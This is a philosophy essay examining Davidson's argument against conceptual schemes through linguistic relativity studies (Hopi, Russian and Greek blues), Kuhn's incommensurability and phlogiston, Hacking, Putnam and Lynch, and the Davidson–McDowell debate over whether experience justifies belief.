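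The dispute about *-ni* is like the one about "yawl". A linguist can translate the ending as "will" or as something closer to "is expected to", and then adjust what he takes the speakers to believe. Evidence about how people use the ending can favour one translation, and linguists can explain both in English. If Whorf had been right about Hopi, he would have found a striking difference in concepts, but by explaining it in English he would also have shown that English speakers could understand it. Malotki's record can't prove Davidson's general claim, because Whorf's error about Hopi doesn't show that no language could be as he described.

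### Russian and Greek words for blue

Colour allows a more controlled test, because researchers can measure both the colours and the speed of people's responses. English speakers can call both a pale sky and a navy uniform "blue", but Russian speakers have to choose between *goluboy* for lighter blues and *siniy* for darker ones. In *Russian blues reveal effects of language on color discrimination*, Winawer, Witthoft and colleagues (2007) compared 26 Russian speakers with 24 English speakers, using 20 shades of blue. They showed each person three blue squares, one above the other two, and asked which lower square matched the upper one. In some trials the two lower squares had different Russian names, and in others they shared one.

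The Russian speakers answered faster when the shades had different names, especially when the shades were hard to tell apart. The English speakers had no such advantage. The Russian speakers' advantage disappeared when they had to remember a string of digits while comparing the colours, but remained when they had to remember a spatial pattern instead. Scientific American's *Our Language Affects What We See* explains that the Russian speakers therefore seem to have silently used the colour words to help them choose.

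BioEd Online's *seeing blues* raises the possibility that Russians have two words because they already see a greater difference between the colours. It mentions a suggested parallel in the tropics, where many people have one word for both blue and green. Strong sunlight may have yellowed their lenses or damaged their retinas, making the two colours look more alike. The digit task counts against this kind of explanation for the Russian result, because remembering digits does not change anyone's eyes.

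A study of Greek speakers suggests that the effect does not always depend on deciding what to call a colour. Greek has the words *ghalazio* for light blue and *ble* for dark blue. Cognition and Culture's *Language and colour, again* presents this 2009 study, in which Guillaume Thierry, Panos Athanasopoulos and colleagues recorded electrical activity in the brain while people watched a series of coloured shapes. The participants had to look out for squares among circles, so they could ignore the colours. About a fifth of a second after the shade changed, Greek speakers' brains responded more strongly to a change between light and dark blue than to one between light and dark green. English speakers did not show this difference.

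Later work is divided on how much language contributes. In 2018, Martin Maier and Rasha Abdel Rahman reported that Greek speakers were more likely to notice a briefly displayed shape when it was light blue on dark blue, or the reverse, than when it was one shade of green on another. In 2020, Jasna Martinovic, Galina Paramei and Joseph MacInnes returned to the Russian blues and emphasised the limits of language's influence on telling colours apart.

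Even if all the positive results hold up, they show only local effects. A pair of colour words may help people compare certain shades more quickly and affect an early stage of vision. But both groups in the Russian experiment could see the squares and find the match. The researchers could describe the whole experiment in English, including where Russian speakers draw the line between *siniy* and *goluboy*. Anyone could learn the distinction from a row of samples. These results support the view that concepts influence perception, but not that Russian speakers impose a form on experience that English speakers can't grasp. They don't bear directly on Kant, whose categories are far more general than any word for blue. Speakers of both languages use the category of substance, for example, when they treat a square as a thing that has a colour.

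## Conceptual schemes that are not whole languages

Davidson's arguments about translation apply to schemes that are languages. Wang thinks a defender of schemes should deny that schemes are whole languages. Nobody supposes that all Chinese speakers share a view of the world just because they speak Chinese, and English can express both a theory and its denial. For Wang, a scheme is the part of a language or science that determines what its users can say. Like a filing system, it is neither true nor false. If he is right, Davidson cannot argue that a scheme fits the evidence only by being largely true. Several philosophers have proposed schemes of this sort, though they disagree about what a scheme determines.

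### Kuhn's taxonomies

*Kuhn's Changing Concept of Incommensurability* (1993) distinguishes three phases in Kuhn's account. At first he thought rival scientists differed in their methods, observations and concepts. He then restricted incommensurability to meaning, and finally to a local failure of translation between small groups of terms. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Incommensurability of Scientific Theories* separates this last idea from incommensurability of method, which concerns the changing values scientists use to compare theories. Davidson's arguments about translation do not bear on differences of method.

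In *The Road Since Structure* (1990), a late paper, Kuhn concentrates on kind terms, such as "dog", "gold" and "planet". Under his no-overlap principle, two kind terms can apply to the same thing only if one kind includes the other. A dog can also be a mammal, but not a cat. People who come across a platypus, which lays eggs and suckles its young, have to redraw part of their classification rather than just add a word. Kuhn calls a community's structured set of kind terms its lexicon, and says "conceptual scheme" might be a better name, since people need such a structure before they can have any beliefs.

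Kuhn's clearest example comes from astronomy. For Ptolemy, the planets were the bodies that wander against the fixed stars, so they included the Sun and the Moon but not the Earth. For Copernicus, the planets travel around the Sun, so the Earth is one of them and the Sun and the Moon are not. The two kinds overlap, since both contain Mars and Venus, but neither includes the other. Kuhn concludes that a follower of Ptolemy could not express "planets travel around the sun" in his own vocabulary, and that the no-overlap principle would stop him from adding the Copernican kind to it. He would have to learn a second vocabulary and remember at all times which one he was using, which Kuhn says would make him bilingual but not a translator.

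Kuhn argues in *Dubbing and Redubbing* that definitions cannot bridge the gap, because students learn terms such as "force" and "mass" together, from examples, along with the laws that contain them. He imagines one group of physicists who learned "mass" through Newton's second law, that force equals mass times acceleration, and then discovered the law of gravity by observation. Another group learned "mass" through the law of gravity and discovered the second law by observation. The two groups agree about every ordinary case. But if the Moon strayed from its predicted path, the first group would feel free to change only the law of gravity, and the other group only the second law. If physicists had to give up both laws, they would have to change what "mass" means. Davidson could welcome this example, because it is another case in which people acquire a meaning and a set of beliefs together.

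### Phlogiston

Kuhn (1983), in *Commensurability, Comparability, Communicability*, says that when a change of theory changes the meanings of scientific terms, nobody can define all the terms of one theory in the vocabulary of the other. His main test case is the phlogiston theory, which most chemists accepted for much of the eighteenth century. They thought a body burns because it contains phlogiston, which it gives off into the air, and that a candle in a closed jar goes out when the air can hold no more. They also thought a metal heated in air loses its phlogiston and crumbles to a powder called a calx, which turns back into metal when heated with charcoal because charcoal is rich in phlogiston. Chemists now think the burning candle and the heated metal combine with oxygen, and that charcoal takes the oxygen out of the calx.

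This suggests translating "gives off phlogiston" as "combines with oxygen", and "contains phlogiston" as "is not combined with oxygen". These translations work in some sentences but not others.

| What a phlogiston chemist might say | What the rule gives | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A metal gives off phlogiston as it becomes a calx. | A metal combines with oxygen as it becomes a calx. | A true sentence that a modern chemist can use in the same situations |
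| Metals look alike because they all contain phlogiston. | Metals look alike because they are not combined with oxygen. | An explanation that nobody has accepted |
| Inflammable air is phlogiston. | Nothing | "Phlogiston" would have to mean hydrogen here |

The names of the gases cause similar trouble. *Chemical Revolution*, a set of university lecture slides, gives two modern equivalents for "phlogisticated air", carbon dioxide and nitrogen, and two for "inflammable air", methane and hydrogen.

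Kindi (2017), in *A Reconsideration of the Relation Between Kuhnian Incommensurability and Translation*, reports Kuhn's view that some statements of phlogiston theory are easy to translate into modern chemical vocabulary. Others are hard to translate because "principle" no longer has any meaning in chemistry and "element" has taken on new functions. In the older theory, a principle was an ingredient that gave its own character to whatever contained it. Phlogiston was the principle that made bodies burn and metals shine, so the word connected facts that chemists now explain separately.

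Edward's *Translation, history of science, and items not on the menu* sets out and criticises an argument that the psychologist Susan Carey built on this example. A historian putting an old text into modern English can keep the word "principle" and explain it in a note, or use different modern words for it in different places. Carey says that the note teaches readers some of the old language instead of translating it. She also rejects using several modern words, because the original used one word throughout and the new text makes no sense as a whole.

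Edward objects that no relevant notion of translation supports both complaints. If translating means expressing the same propositions, a disjointed text still counts as a translation, and so does a note that defines the old word in modern terms. If translating means letting rivals understand each other well enough to argue, the disjointed text fails but the note still counts. Edward is right about the note but less convincing about the disjointed text, which may not express all the same propositions. If "phlogiston" is translated one way in a sentence about burning and another way in a sentence about metals, the text no longer contains the claim that the *same* ingredient explains both.

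Davidson joked, in a remark Kindi quotes, that Kuhn describes science before a revolution "using—what else?—our post-revolutionary idiom." Kuhn answers that a historian teaches readers the old vocabulary rather than translating it. But someone could reply, as with "taboo", that this teaching simply adds some words to English.

### Whether English can absorb the old words

The no-overlap principle gives Kuhn a reason to deny that borrowing solves the problem. If we add Ptolemy's "planet" to our vocabulary, we have two overlapping kinds. Kuhn allows the addition only if speakers keep the old terms apart and reserve them for purposes such as history. He compares the old terms to "grue", a word the philosopher Nelson Goodman invented. Roughly, a thing is grue if it is green and examined before a certain date, or blue and not examined before then. We understand the word, but we do not use it to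 predict the colour of the next emerald.

The comparison with "grue" supports Davidson more than Kuhn. Goodman defined "grue" in ordinary English, so we can translate any sentence that contains it. We avoid the word because it is useless for prediction. A modern astronomer can similarly list the seven bodies that Ptolemy called planets and say, truly, that they all move against the stars. Chemists in 1750 thought water was essentially liquid, so "H₂O", which also covers ice and steam, does not translate their word. Kuhn concedes, however, that "liquid H₂O" picks out the stuff they meant.

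The no-overlap principle is also doubtful in itself. McDonough (2003), in *A Rosa Multiflora by Any Other Name*, points out that scientists constantly use kinds that overlap. Nitrogen, arsenic and bismuth belong to one family in the periodic table, but nitrogen is a nonmetal, arsenic a semimetal and bismuth a metal. Some carnivores are mammals and others are not. If chemists and biologists can use overlapping kinds in a single vocabulary, overlap alone doesn't prevent us from adding Ptolemy's category of planets to our own vocabulary.

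Kuhn could limit the principle to terms that answer the same question, such as "What sort of heavenly body is this?" This would still exclude Ptolemy's kind from our working classification, but because astronomers want one answer to that question, not because they cannot express the other. Kuhn's examples show real differences in concepts, and Davidson has no reason to deny them. Kuhn insists that two lexicons must overlap in major ways, or nobody who had one could learn the other.

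### Hacking's styles of reasoning

The Canadian philosopher Ian Hacking accepted much of what Davidson said about translation but looked for other ways in which conceptual schemes could differ. In "Language, Truth and Reason" (1982), he proposed that people reason in different styles, such as mathematical proof, laboratory experiment and statistical inference, which have developed at different times. A style makes a sentence a candidate for truth or falsity by giving people a way to argue for or against it, but it does not make the sentence true.

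Hacking's example is the sixteenth-century physician Paracelsus, who recommended mercury for syphilis. Paracelsus reasoned that the metal bears the sign of the planet Mercury, which also governs the marketplace, where people catch syphilis. The words are easy to translate, but according to Hacking, we don't understand how any of this could be a reason, so we can't call such sentences either true or false. Kuhn adopted the idea in his late work. He assesses a scientific statement in two stages, asking first whether the lexicon makes it a candidate for truth or falsity, and then whether the evidence justifies asserting it.

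This view avoids Davidson's arguments about translation, because Hacking neither relies on untranslatable languages nor lets a sentence be true in one scheme and false in another. But a translator of Paracelsus still has to say under what conditions his sentences would be true. If she explains that he believed in a real bond between metals and planets, most of us will say that there is no such bond and he was wrong. If she can't explain what he believed, we have less reason to think that he asserted anything. Many readers of Paracelsus may be in the state Hacking describes, but it seems that a good historian can get them out of it.

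Statistics looks like a better example for Hacking. In 1500, nobody could have argued about the median age at death in London, because nobody had the records or the method. But the Londoners who died that year had lived to certain ages, so there was a median. The new style of reasoning let people state and investigate this truth without creating it. Inflation is different, because there is no single rate until statisticians decide which goods to include and how much weight to give each. Here a style of reasoning does help determine which claims can be true or false. Still, anyone can learn what the statisticians decided, and two price indexes that give different rates do not contradict each other.

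### Wang's truth-value gaps

Wang thinks Davidson took from Quine the false assumption that people with different schemes give opposite truth values to the same sentences. Wang holds that one side typically gives the other side's most important sentences no truth value at all. He traces these gaps to conflicting presuppositions. "The king of France is bald" presupposes that France has a king. France has no king, so some philosophers, following Strawson, hold that the sentence is neither true nor false. Similarly, the diagnosis of excess yin by Wang's Chinese physician presupposes that health depends on a balance of yin and yang, which the Western physician does not accept. Wang finds the same kind of gap between Ptolemy and Copernicus, Newton and Einstein, and the phlogiston and oxygen theories.

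He describes some of these conflicts well. A modern chemist who is asked whether charcoal or sulphur contains more phlogiston will reject the question rather than answer it. But a gap in truth value does not require a second scheme. English speakers who think the sentence about the king is neither true nor false still understand it, and can explain in English what is wrong with it. The Western physician also has to know roughly what yin is supposed to do before she can reject what her colleague presupposes. Until then, her silence may show only that she has not learned the theory.

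Wang also claims that the principle of charity cannot be applied, because two rival schemes share no truths. This contradicts his own view that evolution has given human beings a common stock of basic concepts, including space, time and the identity of objects, and that people in different cultures share an everyday experience of trees, rivers and other people. An interpreter can therefore begin with sentences about trees and rivers and work towards sentences about yin.

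### Putnam's three or seven objects

The philosopher Hilary Putnam connected schemes with the question of what exists. In the late 1970s he began to defend a view he called internal realism. He held that it makes sense to ask what objects the world consists of only within a theory or description (Thompson 1991, *Is Internal Realism a Philosophy of Scheme and Content?*).

Putnam's best-known illustration is in *The Many Faces of Realism* (1987). Imagine a world that contains three individuals, *a*, *b* and *c*. On the usual way of counting, it contains three objects. But some logicians hold that any two or more individuals together make up a further object, called their sum. They would list seven objects:

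*a*, *b*, *c*, *a*+*b*, *a*+*c*, *b*+*c*, *a*+*b*+*c*

In a world of *n* individuals, someone who counts only the individuals would count *n* objects. Someone who also counts every combination of individuals as an object would count 2ⁿ − 1, because each individual can be in or out of a combination, and the empty combination is excluded. Putnam thinks that both counts are correct, and that there is no further fact about how many objects there really are.

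If "object" has the same meaning in both descriptions, they contradict each other, and at least one of them is false. A philosopher who believes in sums may take this view and say that the other person has missed four things. Davidson would instead look for a translation, and it is easy to find one. Where the believer in sums says "some object", we say "one or more individuals". Where she says that one object is part of another, we say that all of these individuals are among those. Suppose that *a* is red and the others are black:

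- "Some object is partly red and partly black" becomes "Some individuals include a red one and a black one."
- "There are exactly seven objects" becomes "There are exactly seven ways to choose one or more individuals."

In the other direction, "There are exactly three individuals" becomes "Exactly three objects have no smaller parts." The two ways of talking therefore seem to differ only in notation, as Celsius and Fahrenheit do.

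A believer in sums could object that the translation leaves out her claim that *a*+*b* is *one* thing. She has a point, because a translation can keep every truth value and still change the meaning, as the altered rule for "bim" did in Minim. But then she and her opponent disagree about whether sums exist, and they can state their disagreement in a language they share. If the translation leaves nothing out, they don't disagree. Either way, we don't need to say that the truth about the three individuals depends on a conceptual scheme.

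Thompson raises a further problem for Putnam, who also accepted a principle of charity. Putnam thought that to interpret people we must credit them with our concepts, even if they have different conceptions of the same things. That seems to leave everyone with the same scheme. Thompson argues that a scheme nobody could lack explains nothing, but that if Putnam allows several schemes, he must accept the relativism he rejects.

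### Lynch's networks of concepts

In *Truth in Context* (1998), the American philosopher Michael Lynch compares three models of a scheme. On the Kantian model, a scheme is a set of basic categories. On the Quinean model, it is a language whose speakers hold certain sentences true. Lynch, like Wang after him, thinks Davidson refuted only this model. On the third model, which Lynch takes from Ludwig Wittgenstein and prefers, a scheme is a network of concepts embedded in people's practices, some more basic than others because more depends on them. Wittgenstein compared our firmest convictions to a river bed. The bed guides the water, but the water slowly moves the bed, and no sharp line separates the two.

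Ownership shows how this might work. Suppose the families in a valley have rights to graze certain fields or pick fruit there, but nobody may sell a field or keep others off it. If a visitor asks who owns a particular field, her question has no correct answer. Learning one new word won't solve her problem, because "rent", "trespass" and "inherit" depend on "own", and all of them depend on what people do with land. Lynch's model explains why the difference between her concepts and theirs is more than a missing word.

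Davidson can accept the whole description. The visitor can learn who may graze which field, and can report it at home in the words I have just used to describe the valley. Lynch also holds that people with different schemes can share a thin concept, such as the concept of an object, and extend it in different ways. This lets him say that Putnam's two counters are discussing the same topic. But an interpreter can also start from the concept they share.

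### What these schemes apply to

Davidson's deeper objection concerns content, and Wang presents it as a dilemma. If the content is free of all concepts, nobody can say what it is or how it could justify a belief. If concepts have already shaped it, it is not the neutral material that the dualism requires. Wang accepts that neutral content is a myth. He thinks that schemes such as the two medical theories apply to ordinary experience, which our basic human concepts have already shaped, a view he calls "commonality without neutrality." He still mentions an input from nature behind the basic concepts, "whatever it may be", but says it serves only to remind us that no single scheme is final. Davidson has little reason to object to an input with so limited a role. The difficulty for Wang is that people can describe ordinary experience to each other and use those descriptions to begin explaining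 their theories.

Kuhn is more exposed to Davidson's attack. He calls his position "a sort of post-Darwinian Kantianism", because a lexicon makes experience possible, as Kant's categories do, but can change over time. Kuhn denies that people invent the world, since they find it already in place and it does not conform to their wishes. But he adds that something permanent must underlie all the changes, and that it is outside space and time and cannot be described, like Kant's thing in itself. This is the neutral content that Davidson attacks. Kuhn's examples do not depend on it. We know that Ptolemy and Copernicus classified some of the same bodies because both could point to Mars. If Kuhn gave up the neutral content, he could keep everything he says about kind terms, but he could no longer use that content to explain what different lexicons have in common.

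Hacking offered a way to describe conceptual schemes without assuming neutral content. McDonough reports that Hacking read Kuhn as saying that a scientific revolution leaves individual things as they were and changes the kinds into which scientists sort them. These individual things, such as Mars or a lump of charcoal, are not neutral content, because we can name and describe them. Hacking's own styles of reasoning do not need neutral content either, because a style is a way of finding things out, not a form imposed on some material.

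Putnam's position is less clear. He wrote that "we cut up the world into objects" when we introduce a scheme, which raises the question of what the world was like before we cut it. According to Thompson, Davidson took internal realism to involve the dualism of scheme and content. But in 1987 Putnam rejected the comparison of the world to dough that we cut into biscuits. He pointed out that to say what parts the dough has, we must again choose whether to count sums among them. His example begins with three individuals that both sides can name, so it works without any uncut dough. Lo Monaco (2009), in *De la crítica de Davidson a la idea de relativismo conceptual*, quotes a later remark of Putnam's, which Davidson could also accept, that some facts are there for us to discover, although we can say so only once we have adopted a language.

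Lynch's networks apply to fields, debts and other things that people already deal with, so Davidson can also accept this sense of "scheme" as harmless. They still disagree about Lynch's conclusion that facts themselves are relative to schemes. This conclusion is plausible for ownership, because people's practices help to settle who owns a field. It is much less plausible for astronomy, because once people have decided what to call a moon, their practices don't affect how many moons Mars has.

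## What experience contributes once the distinction is dropped

Kuhn, Putnam and Lynch could all give up neutral content and keep most of their examples. But many philosophers thought that this content, which we receive through the senses before we apply any concepts, gives us our reasons for believing things about the world. If we receive nothing of that kind, Davidson has to say what experience does instead. He gives his answer in essays collected in *Subjective, Intersubjective, Objective* (Davidson 2001).

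### Causes and reasons

In "A Coherence Theory of Truth and Knowledge" (1981), Davidson claims that "nothing can count as a reason for holding a belief except another belief." Suppose a woman sees a green light flashing and comes to believe that a green light is flashing. Her visual sensation seems to justify her belief, and Davidson considers several ways it might.

We could identify a person's sensation of a flashing light with a belief. Davidson thinks Hume did this when he failed to distinguish perceiving a green spot from perceiving *that* a spot is green. But a belief that goes no further than the sensation can't support any conclusion about lights. We could say instead that she can't be wrong about her own sensations, which would make her belief about the sensation certain but would not connect the sensation to the light. Or we could say that the sensation justifies her belief about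 the light even if she has no beliefs about the sensation. Davidson replies that *we* might then infer that a light is probably flashing, because we know about her sensation, but she could not. He asks whether the sensation would still justify her belief about the light if she thought she wasn't having the sensation.

Davidson concludes that a sensation causes a belief without being a reason for it. The fact that sensations are causes is not enough to show this, since one thing can be both a cause and a reason. Davidson himself had argued in 1963 that a person's reasons for acting cause her actions. The argument therefore depends on his other premise, that a sensation is not an attitude towards a proposition and so cannot stand in a logical relation to a belief. This premise is plausible for an itch but less obvious for the experience of seeing a green light, which seems to present the world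 as being a certain way.

Davidson also argues that sensations would be poor evidence for beliefs. If they merely cause beliefs, they do not support them, and if they carry information, that information could be false ("they may be lying"). He therefore rejects *epistemic intermediaries*, things we would have to rely on as evidence about the world, but accepts causal intermediaries, such as light and nerve signals. In 2001 he regretted having given many readers the impression that perception plays no part in our beliefs. On his view, someone perceives that it is snowing when the falling snow, acting through her senses, causes her in the right way to believe that it is snowing.

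"The Myth of the Subjective" explains that philosophers wanted epistemic intermediaries because they were looking for evidence that a person could not be wrong about. Since anyone can be wrong about the world, they described this evidence without mentioning anything outside the mind. But then a person could have the same evidence in a completely different world, and nothing in it would show what it was evidence of. Davidson thinks this picture of the mind as the spectator of an inner show also produced the dualism of scheme and content. He extends the criticism to Quine, who treats stimulations of the sense organs as our evidence. These stimulations are physical, not private, but we can also describe them without mentioning their causes.

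### How a belief gets its object

If only beliefs can support beliefs, it seems that all of a person's beliefs might fit together and still be false. Davidson replies that our simplest beliefs are about the things that usually cause them. If a child learns to accept a sentence when there are fires nearby, and fires go on causing her to accept it, the sentence is about fires. She may be wrong on a particular evening, but if something else had regularly caused her to accept the sentence, it would have been about that instead. Davidson thinks sceptics often argue from the fact that any belief may be false to the conclusion that all of them may be. This doesn't follow, just as it doesn't follow that every player may lose a tournament because any one of them may.

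On Davidson's view, the content of a belief depends on its history. He imagines that he learned the word "porcupine" from porcupines and cannot tell them from echidnas. His word still refers only to porcupines, so he makes a mistake when he calls an echidna a porcupine. He compares beliefs to sunburn, since a burn from a sunlamp would not be sunburn even if it were physically just like one from the sun.

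Davidson later withdrew the name "coherence theory", because coherence is only consistency and his main claim was that beliefs are by their nature mostly true. That claim relies on the account of interpretation that Bennett criticised, but the point about causes can be accepted without it.

There is a difficulty, because every belief has many causes. When a dog walks in and a child says "dog", the causes include the dog, the light it reflects, the pattern on the child's retina and the dog's parents. Davidson thinks we can single out the dog only as an interpreter does, by finding a cause to which two people both respond. He calls the arrangement *triangulation*, and in simplified form it works like this:

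1. The child responds in similar ways to things that she finds similar, such as dogs.
2. A teacher also finds dogs similar, and finds the child's responses to them similar.
3. The teacher rewards the child for saying "dog" when the teacher sees a dog.
4. The child comes to respond both to dogs and to the teacher's reactions.
5. What the child's word is about is the cause that she and the teacher share.

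The child's response is not about the pattern on the child's retina, because the teacher is not responding to that pattern. Triangulation is also meant to explain how anyone gets the idea of being wrong. A sunflower that turns towards a lamp has, in a sense, made a mistake, but it can't think that it has. Davidson holds that having a belief requires understanding the difference between what one thinks and what is so, and that a creature can acquire this understanding only by communicating with others.

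Triangulation rules out causes inside the child, but it leaves several outside her. She and the teacher both respond to the dog, to the side facing them and to the light in the room. Davidson can answer that they also go on to treat the same things as similar. If both say "dog" again when the animal turns round or someone dims the light, the word is not about the side they first saw or the lighting.

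But a similar test seems to work for one creature alone. A cat keeps stalking the same bird while the image on its retina grows, shrinks and changes shape, which is good reason to say it is tracking the bird and not the image. Davidson grants that *we* can see such an animal as responding to objects, but denies that this justifies crediting it with thoughts about them. So he needs the claim that thought requires communication, which triangulation illustrates more than it proves.

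### Quine's reply

Quine answered Davidson in "On the Very Idea of a Third Dogma". According to Bergström's *Davidson's objections to Quine's empiricism*, Quine distinguishes empiricism as a theory of truth from empiricism as a theory of evidence. The first holds roughly that a sentence is true if it follows from a theory that fits all possible sensory evidence, and Quine agrees that Davidson has refuted it. He keeps the second, which concerns what entitles us to our beliefs, because he thinks it makes scientific method "partly empirical rather than solely a quest for internal coherence". The distinction is sensible because the same observations support both Newtonian theories about the motion of the solar system, though at most one is true.

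Bergström explains that Davidson still objected to Quine's account of meaning, which ties the meaning of a sentence such as "That's a rabbit" to the sensory stimulations that would lead a speaker to accept it. Davidson calls this a *proximal* theory because it fixes meaning by something near the speaker. His own *distal* theory fixes it by the rabbit itself. Suppose warthogs give one speaker the stimulations that rabbits give another. On the proximal theory, both speakers mean the same thing by the sentence, and the first is wrong every time he uses it. On the distal theory, the first speaker is talking about warthogs, and both are usually right.

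Bergström doubts that the example is fair to Quine. Each person's stimulations consist in the firing of his own nerve endings, so two people can't strictly have the same ones. Bergström suggests that stimulations determine when a person is disposed to accept a sentence, and that two people mean the same by it if they have the same dispositions. Quine himself said that his observation sentences, like Davidson's, are about the distal world. Bergström also finds a problem for Davidson, who says that people share a meaning when *identical* events would cause them to accept a sentence. Yesterday's rain and today's rain are different events, so the meaning of "It's raining" would seem to change from one day to the next. Davidson can avoid this by speaking of events that people find similar, as he does in his account of triangulation.

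Davidson and Quine disagree less about evidence than they appear to. A physicist who defends a theory cites what her instruments showed, not what happened on her retina, and most people who have good evidence know nothing about their nerve endings. So Davidson is right that sensory stimulations are not anyone's reasons for belief. But Quine wanted to explain scientifically how people get from so little sensory input to so much theory, and that explanation requires only that stimulations cause beliefs.

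### Sellars and the Given

Davidson later said that he should have credited his attack on epistemic intermediaries to the American philosopher Wilfrid Sellars, who criticised what he called the myth of the Given in "Empiricism and the Philosophy of Mind" (1956). The Given is something we are supposed to receive in experience without the help of concepts or other knowledge, and which is still supposed to justify our beliefs. Philosophers often put Sellars's argument as a dilemma, much like Wang's about neutral content:

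- If what we receive has no conceptual content, it does not present things as being one way and not another, so it cannot support any particular belief.
- If it does have conceptual content, we can receive it only if we already have concepts and know other things, so it is not simply given.

Sellars argued against philosophers who thought that knowledge begins with sense data, such as a red patch in one's field of vision. They wanted to hold three claims that can't all be true: that sensing a red patch is already knowing that it is red, that nobody has to learn to sense, and that people do have to learn to know that something is red, since this means classifying it.

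Saying how something looks is more cautious than saying how it is, but it depends on more knowledge. Sellars makes this point with a story about John, who sells neckties. After his shop gets electric lighting, John calls a tie green, then takes it outside and finds that it is blue. He learns to say indoors that the tie "looks green". To understand this phrase, he must already know what it is for a tie to *be* green, and in what light people can tell.

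Sellars also required a person who reports a colour to know that such reports are reliable. This seems too strict, because a three-year-old can know that there is milk on the floor without having any opinion about the reliability of her reports. The dilemma doesn't need this requirement, but it does need the assumption that only someone with concepts can have experiences that present the world as being a certain way.

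### McDowell's criticism and his remedy

John McDowell accepts Sellars's argument and agrees with Davidson that the dualism of scheme and content fails. But in *Mind and World* (1994) he rejects Davidson's conclusion that experience only causes beliefs. If it did only that, he argues, it could at most excuse them. If a hypnotist makes me believe that it is raining, nobody can blame me for the belief, but I have no reason for it. McDowell thinks that unless experience gives us reasons, our thinking is "a frictionless spinning in a void".

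McDowell's complaint is only partly about knowledge. *Sobre a possibilidade de pensarmos o mundo* (Alves, 2008) separates an epistemological worry, about how our beliefs can be justified, from a transcendental one, about how our thoughts can be about the world at all. McDowell thinks that Davidson felt only the epistemological worry. Davidson traces the dualism to a desire for evidence that is safe from doubt. *Conceptual schemes and empiricism* (Coll Mármol, 2007) reports McDowell's reply that this can't be what led Quine to the dualism, since Quine did not make experience private to keep it safe. McDowell thinks the dualism was a bad answer to Kant's good question of how concepts that we use freely in thinking can have any bearing on reality.

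On Davidson's account, beliefs are about their usual causes. This suggests that if a computer supplies all the experiences of a brain in a vat, the brain has mostly true beliefs about the computer's states. McDowell objects to this implication. As Byrne (1996) reconstructs the objection in *Spin Control*, you and the brain could then have exactly the same kind of experience, although yours is of a dog and the brain's is of an electronic impulse, so the dog would seem to be hidden behind the experience. Byrne suggests that Davidson could reply that what an experience is like depends on what it represents, so the brain's experience is not like yours. Alternatively, Davidson could deny that anyone could interpret the brain, in which case it has no beliefs or experiences.

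Pietroski (1996), in a review of *Mind and World*, asks why someone who accepts Davidson's account of interpretation should still worry that thought is out of touch with reality, since truth is already a relation to the world. He seems right about this transcendental worry, but McDowell has a better case about reasons. Some people with damage to the visual cortex can guess well above chance where an object is, although they say they see nothing there. Suppose one of them immediately believed her guesses. The object would cause her belief through her eyes, just as it does for a sighted person. Yet the sighted person seems to have a reason she lacks, namely that he can see the object. Davidson says that the belief must arise "in the right way", but he does not say what makes a way right.

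McDowell proposes that we use our conceptual capacities passively in perception itself. The senses do not first deliver raw material for the understanding to classify. When I open my eyes, I can't choose how things look. But what I take in, for example that the light is green, is something I could also judge or doubt, so the experience can be a reason for a belief. McDowell calls these capacities conceptual because I can also use them in active thinking, when I ask whether to trust what I see.

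Taking something in is still not the same as believing it. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, two equal lines look unequal because the arrowheads on one point outwards and those on the other point inwards. Someone who has measured the lines believes they are equal, but one still looks longer. McDowell describes experiences as "invitations" to believe, which we can decline.

### Davidson's answer and McDowell's revision

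Davidson replied that he did not see how an attitude with no element of belief could be a reason for anything. He said that "an attitude that carries no conviction would be inert" (quoted in Coll Mármol, *McDowell's Dogmatic Empiricism*, 2007). On this view, what my experience presents can give me a reason only if I accept it, and to accept it is to have a belief.

Coll Mármol also defends Davidson by arguing that McDowell's question assumes the dualism again. We can ask how a system of concepts gets its content only if we assume that one could exist without any. A belief can't be empty, because it is always a belief that something is so, so Davidson does not have to explain how beliefs acquire content from experience. This is a good reply to the transcendental worry, but the case of the guesser shows that McDowell can ask about reasons without assuming any dualism.

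Coll Mármol also denies that illusions show the need for a state between sensation and belief. Following the philosopher Barry Stroud, he says that seeing that a car is blue is already judging that it is blue. Someone who has measured the Müller-Lyer lines will say that they *seem* unequal, not that she sees them as unequal. But whichever verb she uses, the lines still look unequal to her after she stops believing that they are, so how things look to her is not simply what she believes.

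In his other paper, Coll Mármol accuses McDowell of a dogma, the division between active and passive thought. He is right that passivity does not make something a reason, since a tune stuck in my head is passive too. But Davidson also has difficulty explaining what the woman's reason is if she is asked why she believes that the light is green and says, "Because it looks green." If her reason is a *belief* about how the light looks, this belief stands between her and the light much as sense data were supposed to. If she has no reason beyond her general beliefs about lights and her eyesight, seeing the light gives her no reason.

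McDowell later accepted part of Davidson's objection. In "Avoiding the Myth of the Given" (2008), he agreed that if an experience has propositional content, having it is hard to distinguish from taking things to be so. He now says that experience has conceptual but not propositional content. When I see a red bird, my experience presents me with the bird rather than with a claim, such as that the bird is red.

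McDowell also gave up the view that the content of an experience includes everything it allows a person to know without inference. A birdwatcher who sees a cardinal may know at once what it is, but someone who knows nothing about birds might have the same visual experience. The concept *cardinal* therefore need not belong to the experience. The experience presents features such as the bird's colour, shape and position together, and either person can pick one out and make a judgment about it, perhaps finding a word for it for the first time. McDowell still calls the content conceptual because its elements already have the kind of unity that judgments have, an idea he takes from Kant's derivation of the categories.

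The revision avoids Davidson's charge that experience is a belief without conviction, because seeing a bird is not an attitude to a proposition. But it weakens McDowell's original argument. As Pietroski explains, McDowell had argued that experience must have conceptual content because only relations such as implication can warrant a judgment, and a bird, or the sight of one, does not imply anything. He now must say that an experience can entitle me to a belief by making the bird present to me, without serving as a premise. That is plausible, but if experience can justify beliefs in this way, it is less clear why it must have conceptual content.

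### Whether perception can justify beliefs without concepts

Byrne thinks the content of an experience need not be conceptual. An experience has *non-conceptual* content if it presents something as being a certain way and the person can have it without the concepts needed to describe that way. For example, a baby might have an experience that is accurate only if the block in front of her is square, before she has the concept *square*. Davidson's argument that sensations can't justify beliefs does not apply to such an experience, because the experience has a content that an adult could also believe.

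McDowell replies that a person must be able to state her reasons, and that stating them requires concepts. Byrne accepts this for the sake of argument. A woman who believes that a block is square can give her reason as "Because it looks square." She needs the concept *square* to say this, but she already needed it to hold the belief. It does not follow that she needed it to have the experience. Similarly, a vet needs the concept of a fever to report that a cat has one, but the cat can have a fever without having the concept.

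Learning gives another reason to accept non-conceptual content. Children seem to learn what "square" means partly from how square things look, which is hard to explain if nothing can look square to them until they have the concept. Davidson's position is further from common sense than McDowell's. Ayers, in *Sense Experience, Concepts and Content*, calls it consistent but paradoxical, because it allows representational content only to the beliefs and similar attitudes of creatures with language. It therefore denies such content to a cat that sees a ledge and judges its jump accurately.

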